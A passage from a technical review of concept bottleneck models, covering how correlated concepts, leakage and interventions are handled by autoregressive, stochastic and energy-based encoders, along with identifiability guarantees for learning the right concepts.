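The encoder assigns half of its probability to combinations of wing and bill colour that no bird has. A hard CBM averages its label predictions over all four combinations, so half of the weight in that average goes to combinations its label predictor never saw in training. Corrections also have too little effect. If a user tells the model that the wings are black, the bill must be black too, but the bill's score stays at 0.5 until the user corrects it separately.

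Corrections add up when there are many concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correlated concepts may need several corrections. In one experiment it cites, halving the label error took 43 corrections on average when concepts were chosen at random, and still took 12 when they were chosen by a better method.

Several models therefore drop the assumption that concepts are conditionally independent given the input, and learn which concepts tend to occur together. They do not force the concept scores to be independent, so they avoid the loss of accuracy that this causes. It is less clear whether they also reduce leakage, because most of the experiments measured accuracy and the effect of correcting concepts.

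### Predicting concepts in sequence

Soft CBMs usually predict labels better than hard ones. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which gives a soft label predictor two kinds of information that a hard one does not receive. The first is information that an incomplete concept set leaves out. The second is the correlations between concepts, which an encoder with separate outputs cannot express. They extended the hard CBM to supply both.

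For the correlations, they used an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another:

p(c|x) = ∏ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Each concept has a small network that takes features of the image and the values already drawn for earlier concepts. For the blurred bird, the encoder draws "black wings" with a probability of 0.5 and then gives the bill the same value as the wings, so it never produces an impossible pair.

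A correction to a late concept should also change the earlier ones. The model therefore draws many complete sets of concepts, inserting the user's values where they belong, and gives each set the weight

w = ∏ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁), with the product taken over the corrected concepts only.

The label prediction is the weighted average over all sets. If the wings come before the bill and the user corrects the bill to "black", the half of the sets with black wings have a weight of 1 and the other half have a weight of 0, so the model now also predicts black wings.

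Havasi and colleagues tested the encoder on CUB and on hospital records of 17,289 patients. The hospital label was a warning score from 0 to 15, and the 22 concepts were signs such as "severe fever". Both concept sets were complete, so any remaining gap had to come from the encoder. Concept accuracy in the table is the share of cases where the model predicted every concept correctly.

| Model | Hospital, concepts | Hospital, label | CUB, concepts | CUB, label |
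|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independently trained | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, jointly trained, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, jointly trained, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never had all of a bird's concepts right, yet it identified the species correctly 82.1% of the time, which is strong evidence of leakage. Jointly trained soft models also still mispredicted labels after every concept was set to its correct value. The autoregressive model gained the most from corrections on both datasets.

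Part of the improvement on CUB is the gap of 20 percentage points between the independently trained soft model and the plain hard model, and this gap probably comes from longer training. Havasi and colleagues trained the soft models for 60 epochs (passes over the data) and the hard one for 150. Both models fit the same kind of encoder with the same loss, and their concept accuracy on the hospital data was identical. It is fairer to compare the two hard models, which differ by 13 points.

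Part of the 13-point gain comes from how CUB is labelled. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a model that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right by learning 200 lists, one per species. The autoregressive model got every concept right for 81.4% of the birds and the species right for 81.7%, which would be expected if it mostly did this. On the hospital data, where the concepts describe individual measurements, concept accuracy rose by only 2.3 points.

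The sequence is also slow. An epoch on the hospital data took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the plain hard model.

### Adding units for what the concepts lack

For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of binary units without concept labels, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for CUB. The encoder predicts these units from the input, and the label predictor receives them along with the concepts. A second small network predicts the side channel from the concepts alone. When its predictions replace the encoder's, the label prediction depends only on the named concepts. A user can therefore choose between this prediction and the more accurate one that uses the encoder's side channel.

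Comparing the two predictions also gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The score is 1 if the input adds no information about the label once we know the concepts, and 0 if the concepts contain no information about the label. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the concepts were enough to identify every species. This can happen because a concept label may describe something the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly.

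With only some of the concepts available, the model matched a jointly trained soft CBM when it used the side channel. When the guesses replaced the side channel, it matched a model without one. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel contains precisely the information missing from the concepts, but this doesn't follow. For any side channel z,

Σ p(z|c) · p(y|c,z) = p(y|c), summed over the values of z.

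A side channel that duplicated every concept would therefore produce the same result.

They also tested whether corrections still worked. Corrections were about as effective as in a model trained on all concepts, except on CUB with only one or two groups of concepts. This result is also compatible with overlap, since correct concepts helped the CUB model of Zabounidis and colleagues with an untreated residual, even though that model hardly used its concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* also objects that the contents of side channels are hard to interpret and may not be separate from the concepts.

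### A joint distribution over the scores

A faster way to represent dependence comes from Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each image, their encoder outputs a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the logits η of all concepts together:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), with p(cᵢ = 1 | η) = sigmoid(ηᵢ)

The model draws logits η from a distribution that depends on the image, converts them to yes/no concept values and passes these to the label predictor. The concepts are independent once we know η, but they can depend on one another when we know only the image. Unlike the autoregressive model, this model is fast enough to train the concept and label predictors jointly.

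The encoder can represent the blurred bird with two perfectly correlated logits that each have a mean of zero and a large variance. With a standard deviation of 10, both logits are clearly positive or both are clearly negative in nearly all draws, so the impossible pairs receive about 8% of the probability instead of 50%.

When a user corrects concept i, its logit moves from μᵢ to a new value ηᵢ′, and the mean of every other logit shifts in proportion to its covariance with ηᵢ:

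new μⱼ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) · (ηᵢ′ − μᵢ)

The choice of ηᵢ′ matters more than in an ordinary CBM because it also changes the predictions for the other concepts. For a "yes", Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores. If the model's score was already higher than that, confirming "yes" would lower the logit and shift the related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues search for the value that best fits the correction, within a region that is plausible under the model, and let the logit move only in the direction of the correction.

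Before any corrections, the stochastic model's gains were small. Its label accuracy on CUB was 69.9%, compared with 69.2% for the autoregressive model and 67.7% for a plain hard CBM. Over the first few corrections, its concept and label accuracy rose faster than the other models'. The autoregressive model caught up only when users had corrected nearly all concepts. It also took 15 times as long to make predictions, while the stochastic model was as fast as an ordinary CBM.

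However, the model assumes that the logits are related linearly, and its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. For CUB's 112 concepts, the matrix has 6,328 distinct entries per image. A version that needs fewer resources uses one matrix for the whole dataset, which people can inspect to see which concepts are related. It was less accurate than the per-image version on photographs, and did slightly better after corrections only on synthetic data with a fixed covariance.

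The main experiments measured accuracy, corrections and how well the predicted probabilities matched the error rates, but not leakage. The model passes on only yes/no values, but errors in these values can still leak information, and joint training allows the label loss to cause such errors.

**Including the side channel.** In Havasi and colleagues' model, correcting a concept does not change the side channel, even if the two are related. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) places the side channel's units in the same joint distribution as the concepts, so a correction also updates them. It also adds a loss that penalises wrong label predictions made after all concepts have been corrected.

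The model reached 91.8% accuracy on AwA2 with only 9 of the dataset's 85 concepts. A stochastic CBM without additional units reached 68.4%, and a linear classifier given the true values of the 9 concepts reached 76.2%. The additional units therefore supplied a lot of information that the named concepts do not capture. Another test used 500 additional units on an incomplete version of CUB. Corrections barely changed label accuracy without the new loss, but remained effective with it.

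Marcou and colleagues point out that additional units may vary together with the concepts across images and still have almost no covariance with them for any single image. If the image determines both a concept and an additional unit, their covariance in Σ is zero, so correcting the concept does not change the unit.

On AwA2, the first corrections slightly lowered the accuracy of the concept scores, and further corrections raised it again. The percentile rule that Marcou and colleagues used may be responsible. If a concept is present in fewer than 5% of images, the 95th percentile of an accurate encoder's scores still means "no", so a user who enters "yes" moves the related concepts as if the answer were "no". The dip did not occur on CUB, where each concept is present in at least a tenth of the photographs.

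### Scoring whole combinations

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace separate predictions with a score for how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. The score is called an energy, and a lower energy means a better fit:

E(x, c, y) = E₁(x, y) + λ₁ · Σₖ E₂(x, cₖ) + λ₂ · E₃(c, y)

E₁ compares the image with the label, E₂ compares the image with each concept, and E₃ compares the concepts with the label. The probability of a combination of label and concepts is proportional to exp(−E). Without E₃, the concepts would be conditionally independent given the image. E₃ links them, because a label that fits one concept also makes other concepts more or less likely. To apply a correction, the model fixes the corrected concept and calculates the probabilities of the rest. The model can represent non-linear relations, which a covariance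 matrix cannot.

Modelling this dependence makes both training and prediction harder to compute. Training requires a sum over all combinations of concepts and labels, which is impossible with 112 concepts, so Xu and colleagues use a sample of the combinations. Each prediction requires a step-by-step search for the concepts and label with the lowest energy.

The model also drops the assumption that the label depends on the image only through the concepts. E₁ connects the image directly to the label, so the label can depend on information that no concept contains.

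The table shows how often each model predicted all concepts of an image correctly, and its label accuracy. CEM stands for concept embedding model.

| Dataset | All concepts, CBM | All concepts, CEM | All concepts, energy-based | Label, CBM | Label, CEM | Label, energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 36.4% | 39.6% | 71.3% | 75.9% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| AwA2 | 80.3% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
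| CelebA | 38.1% | 45.7% | 47.8% | 24.6% | 33.0% | 34.3% |

The large gain on CUB again looks like the effect of species lists. Accuracy on single concepts rose only from 96.5% for the CEM to 97.3% for the energy-based model. These figures imply that the CEM made at least one mistake on 60% of the photographs, with an average of 6.5 wrong concepts in each of those. The energy-based model made mistakes on only 29%, but averaged 10.5 wrong concepts in each. A model that chooses a whole species list at a time would show this pattern, getting either no concepts wrong or many. On CelebA, where annotators labelled individual faces, the gain over the CEM was two points.

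Correcting some concepts substantially improved the model's predictions of others, and concept accuracy stayed higher than in the other models however many concepts the user corrected. But label accuracy improved less than in an ordinary CBM or a CEM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strict bottlenecks in those models, which give a few correct concepts a large effect on the label. They also present some evidence that their model reduces leakage, but its direct path from image to label makes leakage through the concepts less necessary.

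### Trees and causal graphs

Some dependence between concepts is known in advance, so a model does not have to learn it from correlations. In their survey, Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 model by Sun and colleagues that arranges concepts in a two-level tree, built with the help of a large language model. Other models in the survey similarly link broad concepts to finer ones.

A hierarchy represents entailment well. If "black wings" sits below "dark plumage", a model can rule out black wings whenever the plumage is not dark. But a two-level tree cannot represent a relation between branches, such as matching wing and bill colours. The model also inherits any mistake in the hierarchy, including one made by the language model. Sinha and Zhang say that Sun and colleagues' model addresses leakage, though they report no measurement of it.

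Their survey also lists the decision trees of *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* among the methods that relax independence between concepts, but the branches of these trees show how concepts lead to a label, not how concepts relate to one another. In that paper, Ragkousis and Parbhoo use a tree as the label predictor with an ordinary encoder, and they suggest adding an autoregressive or stochastic encoder later.

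The tree's real contribution is that it measures leakage directly:

1. A first tree learns to predict the label from the true yes/no concepts. Each branch ends in a group of images that the tree no longer splits.
2. Within each group, a second tree may also use the soft scores of the concepts that define the group. All images in the group have the same true values for these concepts, so a further split must rely on extra information in the scores.
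3. The reduction in uncertainty about the label from each such split is the measure of leakage, in bits.

In one case the concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was above 70%.

On three handwritten digits with concepts for length, thickness and width, only three of the 15 groups could be split further when the encoder was trained without the label. The largest leak was 0.23 bits and raised accuracy in its group from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained encoder, the same group leaked 0.97 bits and reached 81% accuracy. The smallest measured leak was 0.006 bits, which could be chance, because a tree uses the best available split and its measured gain is never negative. On CUB, total leakage fell as Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more concepts.

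Limiting leakage to these groups reduces accuracy. With 45 CUB concepts, the combined tree reached 47.4%, only slightly above the hard tree's 46.5%, while a tree that could use soft scores everywhere reached 55.6%.

Causal graphs go further than hierarchies by giving each relation a direction. Dominici and colleagues introduced causal concept graph models in 2025. According to Marcou and colleagues, these models arrange concepts in a causal graph and let interventions spread through it. They do not assume that concepts are independent, but they need a correct graph, and correlations alone generally do not determine which of two concepts causes the other.

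A model that lets changes pass only from causes to effects can also mishandle corrections. In the earlier example of lung lesions and support devices, fitting a device to a patient would not cause a lesion. But if a user points out a device that the model missed in an X-ray, a lesion becomes more likely, and such a model would not raise its estimate for the lesion. Havasi and colleagues' method handles corrections, but they say it cannot predict what would have happened if a concept had been different, because it does not represent causes.

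### When the learned dependence does not last

A joint distribution learned from data includes every stable correlation in those data, whether it comes from biology or from where the pictures were taken. In the earlier dataset, "cow" and "mountains" are each present in half of the pictures, and in 90% of the pictures they are either both present or both absent. A new picture might come from a region where the two are unrelated. In this picture, fog hides the background, and the animal's shape makes a cow 70% likely.

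A model that has learned the training distribution exactly will infer that mountains are 66% likely. The user knows that the land is flat and corrects this. In the training data, a picture without mountains is nine times as likely to show no cow as to show one, so the odds for a cow fall from 7:3 to 7:27, or from 70% to 21%. The user's accurate correction has turned a reasonable prediction into a wrong one. In an encoder with separate outputs, the score for "cow" would have stayed at 70%. It might still have learned to recognise cows by mountains, but the correction would not have made the error worse.

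Spreading the correction can still help if the correlation changes somewhat. If the animal's shape gives no information, spreading the correction lowers the average cross-entropy loss on "cow" as long as the two concepts agree in more than about 73% of the new pictures. Below that, leaving the score at 50% is better.

Training for the stochastic models penalises the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, which represent direct relations between pairs of concepts. Marcou and colleagues say this reduces overfitting to spurious dependencies. The penalty can remove weak relations that arise by chance in a small sample, but it is unlikely to remove the relation between cows and mountains, which is strong throughout the training data.

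Users could also remove a relation themselves by editing the covariance matrix, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention but leave for future work. Setting the entry for cows and mountains to zero would stop the correction from spreading, but the mean μ(x) that the encoder predicts for cows could still depend on mountains.

The main experiments of Havasi, Vandenhirtz, Marcou and their colleagues use test data with the same relations between concepts as the training data, so they show the benefit of spreading corrections under the most favourable conditions. Xu and colleagues tested their model on bird photographs with changed backgrounds and report that it may be more robust. Changing the backgrounds alters how birds relate to their surroundings, but each species keeps its list of concepts, so the relations between concepts stay the same.

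Mistakes by users spread in the same way. A wrong answer about the wings affects only one score in an ordinary CBM, but in a model of dependent concepts it also changes the scores for the bill, the crown and the belly. All of these experiments simulate corrections with the true concept labels, though Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that people are not always right.

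## Requiring a proof that the right concepts are learned

A model can learn exactly how its scores depend on one another even if those scores measure the wrong things. In the dataset of crows and great egrets, an encoder that predicts "black wings" from the bill alone fits the photographs and labels as well as one that uses the wings, so no loss calculated from those data can favour the right encoder on accuracy.

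A guarantee has to state conditions under which the wrong encoder could not fit the data equally well. The formal property is identifiability. A family of models with parameters θ is identifiable if different parameters never produce the same distribution of data. This is usually too much to ask, so researchers settle for identifiability up to an equivalence relation ~:

P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) ⟹ θ ~ θ′

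A proof that the right concepts are learned shows that any two models that fit the data perfectly differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of their variables or the units they use. A heuristic such as sparsity or orthogonality may make a model more likely to learn the right concepts, but it does not rule out the wrong ones.

Unlabelled images are not enough to identify the variables behind them. In the earlier example, an object's size and brightness are independent and normally distributed. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. A decoder can turn the scaled sum and difference back into size and brightness and then draw the object, so a model with the wrong variables generates the same images as a model with the right ones, and collecting more images does not help distinguish them.

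We can use additional information to distinguish the right variables from mixtures of them. If we have pairs of images and know that only the brightness changed between them, a model with the right variables needs to change just one, whereas a model that uses the sum and difference of brightness and another variable must change both. Causal representation learning (CRL) studies which kinds of additional information are enough. It assumes that hidden causal variables, which may affect one another, generate the data. Its methods typically recover these variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

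### Alignment between factors and scores

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines what it means for a model to learn the right concepts. It treats interpretability as communication with a particular person, who may not understand the factors that generate an image. For example, few people know the biological processes that ripen an apple, but almost everyone understands redness. A score is interpretable if the person can give it the name of one of their own concepts without changing what the name means.

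They imagine a user who has a knob for each factor and can watch the scores. If turning the "size" knob moves one score in a predictable direction, the user can call that score "size". Scores M are aligned with factors G if each score has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π assigns one factor to each score and Nⱼ is independent noise. As in GlanceNets, a score must respond only to its own factor, and must always rise or always fall as that factor increases. Here the test is causal: while the factor stays fixed, forcibly changing the others must not change the score. Because scores may be noisy, the rise or fall only has to hold on average.

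The rise-or-fall condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Without it, a score could depend only on size but put the sizes in an arbitrary order, and a user would struggle to interpret the score. Several scores may follow the same factor, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

Alignment restricts the function from factors to scores, but not how the factors are distributed. For example, the scores can be aligned even if wing and bill colour match in 90% of birds, or in all of them.

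### Leakage under intervention

Marconato and colleagues also define leakage differently from work that uses mutual information. They take a label Y that depends only on factors the scores should not capture, and set those factors by intervention to break any statistical link with the named concepts. Leakage is the difference in average log-likelihood between the best prediction of Y from the scores and the best prediction that ignores them.

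This definition detects the leakage in the encoder that predicts "black wings" from the bill, which the mutual-information definitions miss. Suppose we edit the photographs so that half of the crows and half of the egrets have a black bill and the rest a yellow one. The score for "black wings" now follows the bill and reveals its colour completely, so the leakage is one bit. An encoder that uses the wings has no leakage on the same photographs.

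Aligned scores cannot leak in this sense, because they do not respond to the other factors. Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that leakage is zero only if the scores contain no information about those factors. Their argument for this uses the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. Since Y depends on the scores only through the other factors, which we can write as G₋, the inequality gives

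I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;G₋)

The left side can therefore be zero while the right side is positive. For example, a score that depends on the background colour leaks nothing about a label that depends only on an object's position. Finding no leakage for one label does not show that the scores are aligned.

### Concepts that affect one another

The temperature of a piece of metal affects its colour, so turning the "temperature" knob changes the scores for both. Marconato and colleagues show that alignment still makes sense here. An aligned colour score changes because the colour itself changes, and it stops responding to temperature when the colour is held fixed.

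They also allow related variables to mix within a block. For example, a model may represent an object's position by its distance and angle from the centre, while the user thinks of horizontal and vertical position. The user can still understand the block as "position", but a block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to name. They leave the question of which concepts people can comfortably combine to user studies, because the mathematics does not determine it.

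Alignment describes how the scores respond when the world changes, but not what happens when a user changes a score. If the user corrects the temperature score, an aligned model may leave the colour score unchanged. To update the colour score correctly, the model needs causal relations among its own variables that match those the user has in mind. This stronger property is a form of causal abstraction.

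The framework defines a goal but gives no method for reaching it when concepts are dependent. Marconato and colleagues consider GlanceNets, their own earlier model, insufficient when the true concepts affect one another, and they know of no alignment metric that suits this case. Testing for alignment also requires interventions. A program that renders shapes can easily change one factor at a time, but a photographer cannot change only a bird's bill.

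The people who will use the model should provide the annotations, because others may attach a different meaning to the same concept name. The number of annotations needed depends on the model's representation. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching an unaligned representation to ℓ yes/no concepts can take up to 2^ℓ examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If the representation is already aligned, one intervention per concept is enough.

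### Learning variables first and matching them to concepts

Fokkema and colleagues keep the idea of an aligned map but find it from ordinary labelled examples, without interventions at that stage.

1. A CRL method learns d variables, M₁ to M_d, from data without concept labels. The theory assumes that they recover the true causal variables, up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. It assumes the same of the d concepts. Each concept is then a function of exactly one learned variable, and the task is to find out which variable and which function.
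2. Annotators provide the values of all d concepts for n examples. The method computes p features from each learned variable. With p = 1 the feature can be the variable itself, while a larger set of features can represent curves.
3. For each concept Cᵢ, a regression uses the features of all the variables at once. It minimises

(1/n) · ‖Cᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√p · Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖

Here Φ contains the features and βʲ contains the p coefficients for variable j. The penalty, called the Group Lasso, tends to set all the coefficients of an unhelpful variable to zero together.

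4. The variable with the largest coefficients is the best candidate for the concept. Two concepts may have the same candidate, so a final step chooses the one-to-one assignment with the largest total size of coefficients.

The concept score is the fitted function of its matched variable. If the learned variables and the match are correct, the score depends on only one causal variable, so it can contain information about the others only to the extent that they are related to that one in the world.

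Fokkema and colleagues also provide a more flexible version, which uses kernels instead of a fixed set of features. They prove that its matches become correct as the number of labelled examples grows without limit, but they don't say how many examples are enough.

### The theorem and the number of labels

The version with fixed features has a stronger guarantee. It assumes that each concept is a linear function of the features of its variable plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Preprocessing gives every feature a mean of zero and a variance of one, and removes correlation among the features of the same variable. Correlations between the features of different variables must be at most 1/(14a), for some a greater than 1. If p is larger than 1, most of these correlations must be p times smaller still.

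Let δ be the acceptable probability that any match is wrong, and let

λ₀ = (2σ/√n) · √( 1 + √(8·log(d/δ)/p) + 8·log(d/δ)/p )

c = 1 + 24 / (7(a − 1))

If λ is at least 4λ₀, then for each concept, with probability at least 1 − δ/d,

‖β̂ʲ − βʲ‖ ≤ cλ√p for every variable j

where β̂ʲ is the estimate and βʲ the true value. The coefficients of every wrong variable are truly zero, so their estimates are no larger than cλ√p. If the true coefficients of the right variable are larger than 2cλ√p, their estimate stays above that limit, and the method chooses the right variable. Over all d concepts, the whole matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

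With λ = 4λ₀, limiting the error to ε requires

n ≥ (64·c²·σ²·p / ε²) · ( 1 + √(8·log(d/δ)/p) + 8·log(d/δ)/p )

Suppose there are ten concepts and one feature per variable, with δ = 0.05, σ = 0.1, a = 2 and ε = 0.5. Then log(d/δ) is about 5.3, the bracket is about 49.9 and c is about 4.43, so n is about 2,505. Each example needs labels for all ten concepts, or about 25,000 labels in total. The match is guaranteed only if the true coefficient exceeds 1, so the concept must vary at least ten times as much as the noise.

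The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | Largest correlation allowed | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.036 | about 2,500 |
| 100 concepts instead of 10 | 0.036 | about 3,500 |
| Twice as much noise | 0.036 | about 10,000 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.065 | about 159,000 |
| No correlation at all | 0 | about 130 |

Adding concepts only slightly increases the required number of examples, because d appears only inside a logarithm. Correlation increases it far more, and the number grows without limit as the largest correlation allowed approaches 1/14 (about 0.071). The theorem does not apply beyond that value.

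The limit also applies to correlations that arise by chance in the labelled sample. With 2,505 examples, the correlation between two independent variables typically differs from zero by about 0.02. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and if the variables were independent and normally distributed, all 45 correlations would be within 0.036 of zero in only about 3% of samples of this size, compared with about 98% of samples of 10,000. So 2,505 labelled examples are rarely enough to satisfy the theorem's conditions, even when the concepts are independent.

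Some restriction on correlation is unavoidable, because if two learned variables are perfectly correlated in the labelled data, no regression can determine which of them a concept depends on. But the theorem's limit is far stricter. Among the CUB concepts that Heidemann and colleagues compared, more than 1,000 pairs had absolute correlations above 0.2. With one feature per variable, however, the theorem restricts only linear correlation, so the variables can still have strong non-linear dependence.

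### Matching in the experiments

Fokkema and colleagues found that their method works well beyond the limit. In one set of experiments, they generated variables with the same correlation between every pair, up to 0.99. The method still made few matching errors at high correlations if λ was well chosen. In another set, the correlation was 0.5 in the training data and zero in the test data, to imitate a spurious relation that disappears. With a suitable λ, the method predicted concepts and labels more accurately than ordinary CBMs, hard CBMs and concept embedding models. These results support only the matching step, because the researchers simulated the learned variables instead of training an encoder to find them.

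They then used actual encoders. In a synthetic dataset called Action Sparsity, a random neural network turns ten hidden variables into 20 observed numbers. With variables from an encoder called DMS-VAE, the linear version of the method matched all ten correctly from 20 labelled examples. Pairing each concept with its most correlated variable, again one-to-one, worked equally well.

Another encoder, iVAE, separated the variables less cleanly. The linear version mismatched 41% of them with 20 examples and 20% with 100, and needed 10,000 to match them all. Simple correlations still mismatched 14% with 10,000 examples, so the regression was more useful when the encoder was worse.

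A learned variable can be correctly matched to "size" because it is the best match available, yet still measure size poorly. This may happen because the variable also contains other causal variables, or because the fitted function is too simple. The theorem assumes that neither happens, so a correct matching alone is weak evidence that the concepts are accurate. When all the labelled data were available, small neural networks that predicted each concept from a single learned variable were often more accurate than the method, though they took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing time.

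Fokkema and colleagues report that some version of their method always had the lowest matching error or tied for it, but their results include an exception. On a dataset of short time series, with TCVAE, an encoder that penalises dependence between its latents, rank correlations gave 1% errors from 10,000 examples, while the best version of their method gave 8%. With DMS-VAE on the same data, the linear version of their method made no errors. This fits the concern about assuming independence, although DMS-VAE also benefits from using the order of the observations.

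### Comparison with other concept models

The image benchmark, Temporal Causal3DIdent, contains rendered objects whose shape, position, rotation and lighting vary. The researchers split each variable's range in half to make a yes/no concept, and made the label depend on whether at least two of three chosen concepts were present. The table gives results for the version of their method that uses spline features, which can represent smooth curves. Lower impurity is better.

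| Dataset and model | Label accuracy, 20 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | Impurity, 20 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Sparsity, matched variables | 72% | 85% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Action Sparsity, ordinary CBM | 60% | 73% | 88% | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Action Sparsity, hard CBM | 56% | 68% | 89% | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Causal3DIdent, matched variables | 74% | 82% | 83% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
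| Causal3DIdent, ordinary CBM | 57% | 68% | 78% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Causal3DIdent, hard CBM | 57% | 63% | 77% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

On the images, the matched variables gave more accurate labels and purer concepts at every number of examples. On Action Sparsity, they were clearly more accurate with up to 1,000 examples. But the ordinary and hard CBMs, which lack the matched variables' guarantee, had purer concepts from 1,000 examples onwards, and with 10,000 they were also more accurate.

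The likely reason is that the encoder had not separated the causal variables perfectly. Matching does not change the encoder, so if a learned variable mixes two causal variables, more labels cannot separate them. An ordinary CBM, by contrast, keeps adjusting its encoder as labels are added.

The comparison with few labels also favours the matched variables in two ways. Their encoder had already learned from many examples without concept labels, about 800,000 in Action Sparsity, while the CBMs learned only from the labelled examples. Fokkema and colleagues also tried eight values of λ and reported the best one for each number of labelled examples, but someone with only 20 would have trouble finding it.

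### What the guarantee takes for granted

Only the matching step works without interventions, although the paper's title describes going "from data to concepts without interventions". The Causal3DIdent encoders learned from sequences of images in which each causal variable had a 10% chance at every step of being set to a random value. The encoders received a list of the variables that had been set, but not their new values. In Action Sparsity, the encoder could use a record of ten actions, each affecting two of the hidden variables.

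Fokkema and colleagues call this first stage unsupervised. It uses no concept labels, but it does use a list of interventions, which is a strong form of supervision. No such list exists for photographs of wild birds. For the image benchmark, they also had to sort 32 latents into one group per causal variable. They did this by training networks to predict the causal variables from each latent, which requires the variables' true values. The method therefore seems to have used more supervision than the 20 labelled examples in the results.

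The theory also assumes that the concepts correspond one-to-one to the causal variables, but many concepts in ordinary datasets share a variable. "Small" and "medium-sized" both depend on size, and "black wings" and "red wings" both depend on wing colour. The separate regressions could choose the same variable for both concepts in a pair, but the assignment step then forces one concept to take a different variable. A more general version of the theorem allows a concept to depend on a group of causal variables, but each group still belongs to a single concept.

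This assumption conflicts with Marconato and colleagues' view that people's concepts can differ arbitrarily from the factors that generate the data. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest using causal abstraction to cover concepts that summarise several causal variables.

The theorem does not cover yes/no concepts, the most common kind in CBMs. For these concepts, Fokkema and colleagues replace the linear regression with a logistic one and find that it works, but they do not prove it. They add that most current CRL methods cannot identify discrete variables that depend on one another, so the first stage has no guarantee for these concepts either.

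A correct match also does not prevent every kind of leakage in a yes/no concept. Suppose "large" means above a certain size, and the model computes its soft score from a variable that measures size perfectly. The score then depends only on size, but it shows exactly how large the object is. If the label depends on the exact size, the score contains more information about the label than the true value of "large" does, which is concept-task leakage.

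### Replacing independence with factorised support

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth and colleagues propose a weaker assumption than independence, that every combination of values occurs, however rarely. They call it factorised support, because the support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. This assumption is sometimes enough to distinguish the right variables from mixtures of them.

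Suppose size and brightness both range from −1 to 1 and are strongly correlated, but every combination occurs. If we plot the objects by size and brightness, they fill a square, though sparsely in some places. If we plot them by the sum and difference of the two, they fill a diamond. The sum and the difference can each reach 2, but not together, because a sum of 2 requires size and brightness both to equal 1, which makes the difference zero, so the corners around the diamond stay empty.

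Penalising empty corners therefore rules out the sum and the difference but allows size and brightness, even though size and brightness are correlated. Roth and colleagues build this penalty from the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two sets are. They recombine the latent values from a batch of training data and penalise combinations that lie far from any real example.

The penalty needs data in which the rare combinations occur often enough to appear in the batches. It would penalize correct scores in the dataset of crows and great egrets. It would also penalize them for concepts that entail each other, such as "black wings" and "dark plumage", however much data researchers collect. If size and brightness were normally distributed, and so had no upper or lower limits, their sum and difference would also cover every combination, and the penalty could not distinguish the two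 pairs of variables. Even when it finds the right variables, someone still has to provide labels to name them.

### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use differences between classes instead of interventions. If two classes of images differ in only some of their concepts, comparing them can show which part of the variation belongs to those concepts. The result does not assume a particular type of concept or formula for how concepts generate images.

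In exchange, the theory requires the classes to be diverse enough. If two concepts always appear in the same classes, comparing classes doesn't help separate them. The theory can still guarantee that some concepts are learned when the classes are diverse enough for only those. This makes it more suitable for ordinary image collections, which have class labels but no record of interventions. The theory identifies hidden variables but doesn't name them, so users still have to find out which variable corresponds to which of their concepts.

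### Correct labels from wrong concepts

Most of these guarantees concern the encoder, but a CBM also learns a label predictor, and the two can make mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the label is "yes" when a bird's wings and bill are both black or both not black. Even with a correct label predictor, an encoder that gets both concepts wrong for every bird still leads to the correct label every time.

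If the model also learns the label predictor, it can learn the wrong concepts in many more ways. Two yes/no concepts have four combinations, which an encoder can rearrange in 24 ways. For each arrangement, some label predictor reverses the rearrangement and labels every bird correctly. Only one of the 24 arrangements has the intended concepts, and we cannot tell from label accuracy which one the model has learned.

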